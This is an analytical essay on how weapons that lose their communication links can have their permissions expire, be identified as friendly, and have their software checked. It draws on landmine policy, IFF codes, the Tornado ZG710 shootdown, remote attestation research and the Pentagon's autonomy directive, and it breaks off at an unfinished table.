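In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the Arms Control Association called the memo another blow to that treaty. The treaty bans anti-personnel mines with or without timers, and the United States never joined it. Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days and left the interim policy in force until he signs the permanent one. A month after that deadline, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch was still asking him what the policy was.

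The letter also asked whether American forces had scattered Gator mines near Iranian villages in March 2026. CBS News could not verify the pictures, and US Central Command declined to comment. Three weapons experts told the investigative group Bellingcat that the mines looked like a type that Gator dispensers drop. The United States is the only party to the war known to have the system. If the reports are right, this was probably Gator's first combat use since 1991, according to The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* (2026).

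The expiry timer matters more as mine-laying becomes automated. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that a driverless Volcano truck laid two minefields without human assistance in Michigan in May 2026. One Volcano dispenser can spread up to 960 mines over about 32 acres. Ten minefields of that size would leave one mine behind after the timers ran out at the Pentagon's claimed failure rate, while a single minefield would leave between 19 and 48 at the Army manual's rate.

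A commander can't shut off a minefield early. In the Gulf War, some American commanders were reluctant to use mines on ground their own troops might have to cross. The interim policy lets the services buy systems that a soldier can switch on and off remotely. With these, a commander could revoke a minefield's authorization, but only where the signal gets through.

### Why a draining battery fails closed

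A self-destruct timer and a dying battery both end a mine's permission, but they fail in opposite ways. The timer fails open because it must finish its count and set off the charge to end that permission. If a wire has come loose, the mine stays live.

A mine that needs electricity to sense a target and fire can do neither once its battery is flat. The battery is both the timer and the power source, so no other mechanism has to work at the moment of expiry. There is no stored date for anyone to alter and no date check for faulty software to skip.

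The battery's life is its capacity divided by the current the mine draws. A battery that holds 1,000 milliamp-hours and supplies 0.4 milliamps lasts 2,500 hours, or 104 days. Most faults, such as a short circuit or a damaged cell, shorten the battery's life, but it lasts longer if the mine draws less current than its designers planned. At 0.32 milliamps the same battery lasts 130 days, which exceeds the treaty's limit, so designers have to guarantee a minimum current as well as a maximum.

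Battery exhaustion suits scattered mines because nobody comes back to service them. It suits drones less well. Amended Protocol II requires the exhaustion to be irreversible, but a drone's battery is rechargeable, so whoever finds the drone can fly it again. The method is also crude, since American mine batteries run out on dates spread over a month and the explosive remains in the ground. An approver also cannot extend the permission by radio, so an army that still needs the minefield has to lay another. Cryptographic credentials can be renewed remotely, but they need keys and a clock that nobody has tampered with.

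### Friend-or-foe codes

Air forces have long depended on codes that go out of date. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment asks an approaching aircraft by radio to prove that it is friendly. In an encrypted version, the exchange resembles the live key check that a drone could make with its approver, except that both parties hold the same secret key:

1. Before the mission, the two units load the key for the current period.
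2. The air defence battery's interrogator sends a coded challenge.
3. The aircraft's transponder uses the key to work out a reply and transmits it.
4. The battery's equipment checks the reply against the answer it expects.

At a set time, often once a day, every unit changes to the next key. A transponder with the old key then stops giving correct answers, so a stolen set loses its value even if no one finds it. The DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages foreign arms sales, treats the keys separately from the equipment. Buyers had to obtain even a test key through the National Security Agency under rules the DSCA wrote before the newest system, Mode 5, entered American service.

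Several modes can run side by side. Mode 1 is an unencrypted code that anyone who overhears it can copy, so its main protection is being changed regularly. Mode 4 is encrypted, and Mode 5 is its replacement. Armada International, a defence magazine, traces Mode 5 to a 1995 American requirement and gives its frequencies as 1.030 gigahertz for the challenge and 1.090 gigahertz for the reply. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, Mode 5 works alongside Mode 4 and is used in ground systems including the Patriot air defence missile.

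A battery cut off from its commanders can still run an IFF check on an aircraft overhead, provided that both received the current keys beforehand. A drone that fails closed holds its fire when it lacks a valid credential. In IFF, however, the target carries the credential, and the battery holds its fire when it receives a valid reply. Without a reply, the target loses that protection, and it may be either an enemy or a friend with a broken radio or an expired key.

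### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The Royal Air Force lost a crew this way in the first days of the Iraq war, according to the official inquiry's findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Late on 22 March 2003, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, an American Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The soldiers sent an IFF challenge and got no response. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the pilot and the navigator.

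Two codes could have identified the aircraft, but both checks failed. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working but received no reply. The battery could not have used a Mode 1 reply because it had not loaded the Mode 1 codes that all coalition aircraft were using.

Poor communications probably explain the missing Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The inquiry thought this might have made it harder to get the codes. Without its own links, the battery also lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which the inquiry concluded would have made the soldiers more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously",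 meaning apart from its headquarters, but people still made the decision to fire.

The missing Mode 4 reply had a different cause. Ground staff tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the engines started and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches during the flight. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. It concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. McCarthy, who analysed the shootdown in an MIT thesis, rightly calls the fault presumed, since the investigators inferred it after the aircraft was destroyed. Crews had procedures for flying home with a broken IFF, but could use them only if they knew it was broken.

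The inquiry was confident that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but it found only that the lack of Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. If a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, loading the Mode 1 codes into the missile battery would have made no difference.

Silence alone would not have brought the aircraft down. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, but the inquiry thought they should have matched what Iraq was known to have. Training had taught the soldiers to react quickly and trust the system, and had paid little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the soldiers had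 followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense".

Similar mistakes followed within days. FlightGlobal reports that on 25 March an American F-16 fired on the radar of a Patriot battery that had targeted it, and that on 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C, killing the pilot.

The British commander who reviewed the inquiry asked that every aircraft exchange a challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning work for every kind of IFF failure. Both changes let the crew discover a missing credential while they can still act on it, and both would suit any system of credentials.

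### How long a permission has to last

A permission that expires too soon can disable a weapon or, in identification friend or foe (IFF), leave a friendly unit at risk of being fired on by its own side. If it lasts too long, the weapon remains usable after the approver has changed their mind. The longer the weapon is out of contact, the harder it is for a designer to avoid both problems.

Suppose that the approver renews a drone's credential every *R* hours, that each credential lasts *L* hours, and that the drone must keep working through any blackout of up to *B* hours. The hardest case is a blackout that begins just before a renewal arrives. The credential on board is then almost *R* hours old and has *L* − *R* hours left. Those hours have to cover the blackout, so *L* − *R* ≥ *B*, which gives:

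*L* ≥ *R* + *B*

Suppose the approver withdraws permission just after a renewal, and the drone loses contact before the notice arrives. It will accept its new credential for the full *R* + *B* hours. If the withdrawal comes later in the renewal cycle, less time remains, but a drone that has just lost contact always has at least *B* hours left.

| Renewal every (*R*) | Longest blackout to survive (*B*) | Shortest workable lifetime (*R* + *B*) |
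|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 30 hours |
| 1 hour | 6 hours | 7 hours |
| 24 hours | 720 hours (30 days) | 744 hours (31 days) |
| 1 hour | 720 hours (30 days) | 721 hours (just over 30 days) |

Frequent renewal shortens the time a drone can keep working after the approver withdraws its permission, but it does almost nothing when blackouts are long. With daily renewal and a six-hour blackout, the drone may keep working for 30 hours after withdrawal. Hourly renewal cuts this to seven hours. If the drone must survive a month without contact, daily renewal allows 31 days, and hourly renewal reduces that by only 3 per cent.

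A drone in a blackout cannot tell whether a revocation notice was blocked or never sent, and better cryptography cannot change that. If the drone keeps working for *B* hours when its permission still stands, it will also do so when the approver has withdrawn permission. The only remedies are to accept a smaller *B* or to get some kind of message through.

A larger *B* makes it harder for an enemy with a jammer to lock the drone, but it also gives a holder who disconnects the antenna more time to use the drone after the approver has said no. The same applies if a coup changes who the approver is.

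An approver can at least choose a different *B* for each function and mission. A drone could have a 31-day credential for navigation and a seven-hour one for its weapon, so after a long blackout it could still fly home but not fire. The approver can also limit a credential to certain areas or types of target, or cap the number of uses instead of the hours.

A landmine is the extreme case because nobody ever renews its permission. A mine with a 15-day timer can stay active for up to 15 days after its owner wants it disabled. The treaty allows 30 days for self-destruction, which happens to match the month-long blackout in the table, so civilians and friendly troops would wait about as long in either case.

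### Telling the time under jamming

All these figures assume that the weapon's clock is accurate. If the clock might be up to *d* hours fast or slow, the approver has to issue credentials for *R* + *B* + *d* hours, or a fast clock will lock the weapon too early. A weapon whose clock is *d* hours slow will then keep working for *R* + *B* + 2*d* hours.

Ordinary clock drift has very little effect on when a permission expires. A cheap quartz clock gains or loses perhaps 20 parts per million, or about 52 seconds in 30 days. A weapon with its own clock can therefore lose satellite time for a month, and its permission will still expire within a minute of the intended time.

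Satellite time is a poor basis for expiring permissions because an enemy can easily interfere with it. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away. If a one-watt jammer is ten kilometres from the weapon with a clear line of sight, its signal arrives roughly 8,000 times stronger than one sent by a satellite with an effective power of 500 watts. That is enough to stop a simple receiver from picking up the satellite. An enemy can also spoof the signal, setting the clock back to keep an expired credential valid or forward to lock a weapon that still has permission. Military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to imitate, but a strong enough jammer can block those too.

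A countdown avoids much of the problem. The credential can be valid for 30 hours rather than until noon on Thursday, so the weapon only has to measure elapsed time. American scatterable mines already work this way, with a timer that starts at the electronic launch signal.

If a credential's countdown begins when the credential arrives, an enemy who delays the message also postpones the expiry. The weapon can prevent this by sending a random number with its request and starting the countdown at that moment, so a credential that takes two hours to arrive has two hours already elapsed. This needs a two-way link, but only at renewal, when the weapon is in contact anyway. A drone that can receive but not transmit has to rely on signed broadcasts of the time, which an enemy can delay.

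Losing power also must not extend the credential's life. If the timer pauses while the battery is out, the holder can store a valid credential for later use. Designers can give the protected chip its own small battery, or have the weapon treat any interruption as an expiry and require a new credential. The second option fails closed, as a mine does when its battery dies, but a loose connector in flight would disarm the drone until it regained contact.

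### What a captured credential allows

A time-limited credential shows that the approver gave this weapon permission and that the period has not ended, but not who is holding the weapon now. Someone who captures a drone with 20 hours left on its credential may be able to use it for those 20 hours, within any limits the credential sets on area and target. Requiring the holder to enter a code at each launch would help, unless the captor also has the code.

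Over a campaign, these remainders add up. Suppose an enemy captures ten drones a day, each in contact until capture, and cuts the link at once so no revocation notice can arrive. If captures fall at random in a daily renewal cycle, the average credential has *B* + 12 hours left. With *B* at 6 hours, the average is 18 hours, and at any time the enemy holds between seven and eight drones with valid credentials. With *B* at 720 hours, the average is 30.5 days, and the enemy holds about 305.

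The damage also depends on what kind of secret the weapon carries. A drone that checks signed credentials needs only the approver's public key, which cannot produce new signatures. If the credential names that drone's serial number, copying it to another drone achieves nothing, so the loss is limited to one weapon until the credential expires.

An IFF transponder must carry the secret key to compute its replies. A captor who keeps the transponder running can answer as a friend until the key changes, and one who extracts the key can make other equipment do the same. Chips that erase their keys when opened make extraction harder. Capture is more likely when drones carry transponders, because drones crash behind enemy lines far more often than crewed jets do. DSIAC's *Miniature Cryptographic Appliqué for Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Transponders* lists a transponder small enough for a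 drone, with built-in Mode 5 cryptography, that occupies 6.9 cubic inches and weighs ten ounces.

The *R* + *B* bound also applies to these keys. A unit that changes keys every 24 hours and must keep working through a six-hour blackout has to carry two, today's and tomorrow's. For a 30-day blackout it needs 31, and anyone who captures the equipment may get them all.

Commanders who learn of such a loss can order everyone to change keys early, which makes the stolen keys useless against units that load the new ones. Units in a blackout never receive the order, so an air defence battery in that position would keep challenging aircraft with the old key. Every friendly aircraft that had switched to the new key would appear on its screen as a target that did not answer.

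## Checking a weapon's software when no verifier can be reached

A drone's software checks the signature and expiry time on its credential. If someone has replaced that software, the drone may accept an expired credential or fire without one. Attestation can expose the change, but it usually needs a verifier to send a random number and judge the reply, and the drone cannot reach the verifier during a blackout. The main approach in the research is for the device to collect evidence about itself and send it to the verifier when contact returns.

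### Self-measurement

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, proposed a protocol of this kind for devices that nobody attends. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the owner installs a secret key *K*, which the verifier also holds. On the device, only the measurement code can read the key, and nobody can alter that code because it sits in read-only memory.
2. When a timer goes off, the measurement code reads the clock, hashes the device's memory and computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only a holder of the key can produce. The record for time *t* is *M* = (*t*, *H*(memory), MAC(*t*, *H*(memory))).
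3. The device writes the record into one of *n* slots in ordinary memory. Once the slots are full, each new record replaces the oldest.
4. When contact returns, the verifier asks for the latest records and the device sends them.
5. The verifier recomputes each tag, checks that the times fit the schedule, and compares each hash with the value for unaltered software.

The records do not need protected storage. Malicious code can delete or damage them, but it cannot forge one without the key, and the verifier treats a missing or damaged record as a sign of tampering.

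Carpent and colleagues measure the quality of attestation mainly by two intervals: the time between measurements, *T*<sub>M</sub>, and the time between collections, *T*<sub>C</sub>. A change that lasts less than *T*<sub>M</sub> can go unrecorded, and *T*<sub>C</sub> determines how long the verifier waits to learn of a recorded one. In ordinary attestation the two intervals are equal, because each request produces one measurement. ERASMUS separates them, which helps during a blackout because jamming can lengthen *T*<sub>C</sub> without affecting *T*<sub>M</sub>, which the designer sets.

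The device needs enough slots to last until the next collection, so *n* must be at least *T*<sub>C</sub>/*T*<sub>M</sub>. With a measurement every ten minutes, a six-hour blackout needs 36 slots and a 30-day blackout needs 4,320. A record with an 8-byte time, a 32-byte hash and a 32-byte tag takes 72 bytes, so the month's records fill about 311 kilobytes. A drone's main computer can easily store that, but it is several times the total memory of the smallest chips the protocol is meant for. If the slots run out before the blackout ends, the device overwrites the records from the blackout's first days.

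The protocol also depends on a clock that software cannot change. If malicious code could turn the clock back, it could replace an incriminating record with a clean one that has the same timestamp. A separate quartz clock meets this condition, but one that corrects itself from satellite signals does not.

*A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (2026) describes a way to rely less on the clock. The system is meant to show that a person wrote a text. Before the connection drops, the verifier supplies a random number. A protected part of the processor then builds a chain of checkpoints, computing each with a deliberately slow hash from the previous checkpoint and the writer's latest activity. Nobody can prepare the chain in advance without predicting what the writer will do. On a drone, sensor noise might replace the writer's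 activity, but the paper's security argument depends on human input, so someone would have to show that an adversary could not predict or control the noise.

### What measuring costs

Carpent and colleagues built ERASMUS on a simple 8-megahertz microcontroller (a modified MSP430) and on a development board with a 1-gigahertz i.MX6 processor. The modified MSP430 needed about 13 per cent more registers and 14 per cent more logic than the standard design. The i.MX6 took 286 milliseconds to measure 10 megabytes, but only 0.015 milliseconds to package and send stored records.

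Measurement is therefore the slow part, and the time it takes grows in proportion to the memory. At the i.MX6's rate, a 1-gigabyte vision model would take about 29 seconds to measure. Carpent and colleagues say an 8-megahertz device needs 7 seconds to measure just 10 kilobytes. In their simpler design, nothing may interrupt a measurement, so a chip that steers a drone would have to stop steering for those 7 seconds, which it cannot do.

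One proposal is to let the device abandon a measurement when something urgent comes up and repeat it later within a set window. But malicious code could then abandon measurements on purpose or falsely claim a good reason for doing so. The verifier would need a policy for deciding which reasons to accept, which would be hard to set for a drone in combat because it always has a plausible reason to abandon a measurement.

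### The chance of catching a brief change

Suppose the drone measures itself every *T* minutes, and someone alters its software for *d* minutes before restoring the original, with *d* less than *T*. If the change starts at a random moment, a measurement catches it only when it starts in the last *d* minutes before that measurement. The probability of detection is therefore:

*P* = *d*/*T*

If a change lasts two minutes (*d* = 2) and the drone measures itself every ten minutes (*T* = 10), the chance of recording the change is 20 per cent. If ten such changes occur at independent random moments, the chance of recording at least one is about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). Any change that lasts ten minutes or more is certain to be recorded. To be certain of recording a two-minute change, the drone would have to measure itself every two minutes, which means five times as many measurements.

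An adversary who knows the schedule can make and undo a change between two measurements. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest irregular intervals, which the device derives from its secret key. The designer can set a minimum and a maximum interval, though the minimum leaves a short period after each measurement when another cannot follow. If the intervals instead followed an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes, the chance of catching a two-minute change would be 1 − e<sup>−0.2</sup>, about 18 per cent, whenever it began. That is two percentage points lower than a fixed ten-minute schedule achieves against an intruder who starts at random, but it also applies to a well-informed intruder.

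The verifier also cannot detect a change until it collects the weapon's measurements. The patrol drone loses contact at 08:00 and regains it at 14:00. If someone alters its software from 09:29 to 09:31, the scheduled measurement at 09:30 records the change, but the verifier does not receive that record until 14:00, four and a half hours later. The drone may have fired at 09:31. For a change at a random moment in this blackout, the average wait for collection is three hours.

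Investigators can still use the late record to tell which attacks to distrust, and commanders can use it to ground other drones with the same weakness. But the drone has to come back or regain its link first, and a one-way attack drone destroys its records along with itself.

### Hardware that notices or blocks every change

De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and two colleagues showed in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) how to detect software changes made between measurements. Their design, RATA, adds a small circuit that detects writes to program memory and records the time of the latest write in a place no software can alter. At the next attestation, the verifier compares the recorded time with that of the last authorized update. This reveals an unauthorized change however briefly it lasted, even if the intruder restored every byte.

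RATA also takes less computation, because the device authenticates a single 32-byte entry instead of hashing its whole program. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) reports a time of about 50 milliseconds, compared with a second for a full measurement of 8 kilobytes on an 8-megahertz chip. A second version of RATA needs no clock and instead dates changes relative to the verifier's requests. After a six-hour blackout, it would show whether the program had changed since the last contact, but not when.

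RATA detects software changes but does not prevent them, because owners need to update devices remotely. *CASU* (2022), from the same line of research, does prevent them. Its hardware blocks any write to program memory that is not part of an update authorized by the verifier, and resets the chip when software attempts one. A reset is dangerous in a flight controller, though acceptable in a thermostat, so designers could put this protection on a separate small chip that controls only the firing circuit. All these designs are for chips with about 64 kilobytes of memory or less, which is plenty for a switch but far too little for a vision system.

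*GAROTA* (2021) describes a design that guarantees a chosen task runs when a timer or a network message triggers it, even if malicious code controls the rest of the device. If anything interrupts the task, the chip resets and runs it first. A designer could make this task lock the weapon when its credential expires, so that altered software elsewhere on the chip could not skip the expiry check.

### Drones that check one another

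Jamming that cuts a drone off from headquarters may still let it communicate with nearby drones. With equal transmitters and a clear line of sight, the signal from a drone 75 metres away arrives about 18,000 times stronger than one from a station 10 kilometres away. Collective or swarm attestation uses these short links to check many devices together.

The first protocol of this kind, SEDA, arranges devices in a tree. Each device attests its neighbours and passes the results up towards the verifier. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) reports that SEDA can handle up to a million devices. But the tree has to stay intact throughout the process, and moving drones keep breaking it.

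*PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a protocol for devices that move. The devices all derive the time of each check from a shared secret. At that time, each device measures its software and compares the result with a list of good values it carries. It keeps a map with two bits for every member of the group: 10 for healthy, 00 for compromised and 11 for unknown. At first it marks every other device as unknown. About every half-second, it broadcasts its map with a MAC, and it combines each map it receives with its own by a bitwise AND.

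For example, suppose each drone keeps a map of the group in which 10 means healthy and 11 means unknown. Drone A starts with 10 11 11 and drone C with 11 11 10. When they meet, both update their maps to 10 11 10, which shows that A and C are healthy and that the state of drone B is unknown. If either later meets a drone that has heard from B, it learns B's state too. The verifier can afterwards query any healthy member about the whole group, including drones that have since been lost. This partly solves the problem of the one-way drone, because its neighbours can report its last result.

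Ambrosin and colleagues simulated devices with a radio range of 75 metres, moving at random over an area that grew with the size of the group. With about 8,200 devices, 95 per cent of them knew the state of 95 per cent of the reachable group in under 70 seconds. Each message carries 2*n* + 224 bits for *n* devices, so a message for a group of 100 drones is only 53 bytes.

In the simulated version, every device holds the same secret key, so anyone who extracts it from one captured drone could forge maps for the entire group. Individual keys and digital signatures would limit the damage to the captured drone, but on small chips a signature can take a thousand times as long to compute as a MAC.

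### Captured, or merely jammed?

A drone that stops responding may be jammed, out of range, saving its battery or captured. Many protocols, including SEDA, count it as unhealthy. Ambrosin and colleagues reject this inference in principle, so their map includes an "unknown" value, but they let a cautious verifier treat unknown devices as compromised.

*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 protocols and distinguishes two kinds of correctness. A protocol has *weak* correctness if every device it reports as healthy really was healthy. It has *strong* correctness if its reports of unhealthy devices are also true. A protocol that treats silent devices as unhealthy can have only weak correctness. The paper finds that this is usually enough for the people who rely on the result, who care mainly that "healthy" can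 be trusted. It suits weapons poorly, because an enemy with a jammer can cause false reports of unhealthy devices at will.

Some protocols are designed to treat a device's absence as evidence of capture. The reasoning is that an attacker has to take a device offline for a minimum time to open it and extract its secrets. If a device stays silent for longer than that, its neighbours treat it as compromised. The DARPA protocol (unrelated to the Pentagon agency) has devices exchange regular "heartbeat" messages to detect such absences. Another, SCAPI, keeps changing the secret that devices need to take part, so a device that misses an update is shut out.

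Suppose an enemy needs at least ten minutes to open a captured drone, so a group of 100 drones expels any member that is silent for that long. The enemy captures one drone and jams 20 others for half an hour. The group then expels 21 drones, 20 of them healthy. If the group instead lets silent drones rejoin, the captured drone can return with any changes the enemy has made. A longer limit does not help much, because jamming can last for hours and an enemy workshop may need only minutes to alter a drone.

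If all the drones in one valley lose contact at once, jamming is a more likely cause than simultaneous captures. A single drone that loses contact while those nearby stay connected is more suspicious. But an enemy can jam a whole valley to hide one capture, so the group should let a returning drone navigate and relay messages but keep its weapon, the function that matters most, locked until a person has inspected the drone.

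Most collective protocols exclude denial of service and physical attack from their security claims, as Ammar, Washha and Crispo (2018) note in *WISE*, which also excludes both. In Ahmadi and colleagues' comparison, 27 of the 40 protocols have no protection against physical attack. One of those 27, SIMPLE+, gives every device the same two keys, so an adversary who captures one device can impersonate the whole swarm.

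### Malware that moves between members

A group check can also give a wrong result when every drone reports accurately. If the drones measure themselves at different times, malicious code can move from one that has not yet been measured to one that already has. Every drone then passes, even though at least one was infected at every moment of the check. Ahmadi and colleagues find that almost all the protocols they studied have this weakness, because closely synchronizing the measurements is hard.

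*TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty, Kim and Tsudik, 2025) presents TRAIN, a protocol that reduces the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) window. The verifier's request sets a time far enough ahead for the request to reach every device, and all of them attest at that time. Devices without clocks estimate the time from the number of relays between them and the verifier. The verifier receives separate lists of devices that passed, failed and did not reply, so it can apply its own rule to those that did not reply.

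TRAIN also lets a device recognize a genuine request after a long silence. The verifier starts with a secret value, hashes it many times, and gives every device the last result. With each request, it reveals the value one step further back in the chain. Nobody can reverse the hash, so only the verifier can produce the next value. A drone that missed five requests hashes the new value six times and checks that the result matches the last value it accepted.

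TRAIN still needs the network to stay connected throughout each check, and jamming and physical attacks are outside its scope. It was tested on an MSP430 prototype. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later scheme that routes group attestation through a cloud service, so it offers little to a group that has lost its outside link. Recent research has made collective checks faster and better synchronized, but it has done less for groups cut off from their verifier.

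### Keys that altered software cannot obtain

Self-measurement and group checks produce evidence that someone or something must then act on. In sealing, the consequence is part of the check. A protected chip holds a secret and releases it only if the local measurements match the values fixed when the secret was stored. This works without a verifier in reach because the owner decided in advance which measurements to accept.

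The chip is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the kind that accumulates start-up measurements in ordinary attestation. On a PC-type machine, its registers 0 to 7 cover the firmware, 8 and 9 cover the programs that load the operating system, and 10 covers selected software after that (Dave, Wiseman and Safford, 2021, *SEDAT*). Hsu and colleagues note that software can extend or reset a register but cannot write a chosen value directly into it.

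To use this in a weapon, a technician would start the drone with approved software and seal a key to the resulting register values. The key would decrypt instructions that the weapon needs to arm. On each later start, the drone measures its software again, and the chip releases the key only if the new values match. If anyone has altered a measured program, the values differ and the instructions stay unreadable. This resembles the design that Bellovin thought safest for nuclear locks, in which the code is itself a decryption key, except that here the correct software takes the place of the correct code.

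Sealing can therefore prevent a weapon from firing with altered software, which ERASMUS and RATA cannot do. CASU prevents the alteration itself, while sealing only denies the altered software what it needs to arm the weapon.

The protection is strongest at start-up. If malicious code takes over a running program, the registers do not change unless something measures the program again. By then the drone may also have the key in its memory. Designers can reduce this risk by having the drone request the key just before arming and erase it straight afterwards. They can also have a monitor extend a register as soon as it detects a change, so that the chip refuses further requests for the key.

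With sealing, the chip withholds the key after any change to the measured software, even a legitimate one. A security update alters the measurements, so the owner must reseal the key to the new values before the drone goes out. If a technician forgets, or the update leaves one file different from the approved version, the weapon locks, and a mistake in a fleet-wide update could lock every drone at once. The chip also keeps releasing the key to an old version with a known flaw until someone reseals it.

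A sealed key works no matter who has the drone, so the weapon still needs a credential or a code. A thief with access to a laboratory can also attack the chip directly.

### Tests on drones

Most of this work has not been tested outside the lab. Researchers tested ERASMUS, RATA and TRAIN on microcontrollers or development boards, and PADS only in simulation. For the other collective protocols, Ahmadi and colleagues list only boards such as the Raspberry Pi and the Arduino, even for protocols intended for drone swarms.

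There are two partial exceptions, though neither involved a weapon. Sharifi and colleagues report that a research programme called HACMS produced a secure, small experimental drone that used attestation. They also warn that intermittent links threaten the reliability of attestation, and list lightweight schemes for drone fleets as future work. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) tests what it calls dynamic attestation, which checks the messages between a drone and its ground station instead of the installed software. The test ran two common autopilot programs, ArduPilot and PX4, on a simulated mission with 100 waypoints. It took place entirely on one computer, so no aircraft flew and there was no radio link to fail.

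### What a perfect result proves

If the keys are safe, the clock is right and every measurement matches, the verifier can conclude that the approved program was in the measured memory when the device measured it. With RATA, it can also conclude that nobody has changed the program since the logged time.

Of the 40 collective attestation protocols that Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed, 34 measure only the memory that holds program instructions. A drone may keep its target list, the boundaries of its approved area and its current orders in data memory. Someone who changed the boundaries there would change what the drone attacks, and the drone would still pass a check of its program memory. An intruder may also make the approved instructions run in the wrong order, which only one of the 40 protocols checks for.

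Correct software can also act on false information or unlawful orders, and attestation does not check for either. Sharifi and colleagues point out that a flight controller may make unsafe decisions when it receives invalid sensor data. Similarly, unaltered software will carry out an unlawful order if the order has a valid signature.

If a weapon uses AI to recognize targets, its owner would have to include the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in what the drone measures. A match would show that the drone carries the approved model, but not that the model can tell a radar vehicle from an ambulance in snow. If training left it unable to, every drone in the fleet would have the same fault and still pass the check. A model that keeps learning in the field would soon fail the check, whether or not it had improved, because its changing weights would no longer match any approved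 value.

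## What rules require when a weapon loses contact

Even unaltered software needs a rule for what to do when the link drops. For American forces, such rules come mainly from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The first version, from 2012, had a clause on lost communications, but the Pentagon left it out when it rewrote the directive in 2023. In June 2026, President Trump ordered another rewrite.

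The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. If its design lets an operator step in and stop an engagement, it is also operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, although many news reports have said it does. The policy sends most of them to a senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons avoid this review, so developers have a reason to keep a weapon in that category.

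### The clause of 2012

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set a requirement for semi-autonomous weapons carried by unmanned platforms or integrated with them. Designers had to ensure that if such a weapon's communications were degraded or lost, it would not select and engage any target that an "authorized human operator" had not already selected.

Under this clause, a drone could continue an attack after its link failed. If an operator had selected a bridge before the jamming began, that approval remained valid and the drone could still hit the bridge, but it could not add targets of its own. The clause did not cover autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could develop one that chose its own targets in a blackout, provided the senior officials approved it.

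The clause may not have been an outright ban, even for semi-autonomous drones. The words "must be designed" suggest a ban, but the clause appeared in a list of weapons that could go through ordinary procurement, and the next paragraph required senior approval for any weapon intended for use outside that list. The clause therefore worked more like a condition for ordinary procurement, and a drone that did not meet it needed approval from senior officials.

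### What the 2023 text changed

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has no such clause, but its definitions preserve much of the clause's effect. The 2023 text exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work as autonomous weapons. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed has such a mode. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that this wording was new. It is broader than the old clause because it also covers weapons on crewed platforms and applies whatever the reason for switching modes.

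The definitions do not cover unintended switches between targets. Suppose that a drone is following a truck its operator selected, jamming cuts the link, and the tracker loses the truck and locks on to a similar one. The 2012 clause required designers to build the drone so that it would not do this. Under the 2023 text the switch is a failure, and the glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Developers have to minimize failures, which according to the glossary means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Scharre points to a similar softening in the requirement for testing, which once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

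No designer could have guaranteed that a tracker would never slip, whatever the clause required. The clause was useful mainly because it specified an event, loss of the link, so a reviewer could ask a developer to cut the link and show what the weapon did next.

Removing the clause also removed the word "authorized". The 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which would include a soldier who had captured the drone. Both versions cover theft to some extent, since they call for anti-tamper mechanisms and protection against unauthorized parties. But neither version itself requires the weapon to check that the person selecting a target is entitled to do so.

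The 2023 text sets stricter limits on time and area. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete an engagement within a time consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it could not, it had to end the engagement or seek more operator input before continuing. The 2023 version adds limits on geographic area and other operational constraints. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that have no limits on time and geography.

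The 2023 version also replaces "seek" with "obtain". The drafters may not have intended a change in meaning, but the difference matters under jamming. A drone can seek input by transmitting a request, even if nobody receives it. Under the new wording, a drone that reaches its limits in a blackout has to stop because it cannot obtain input until the link returns.

| Question | 2012 version | 2023 version |
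|---|---|---|
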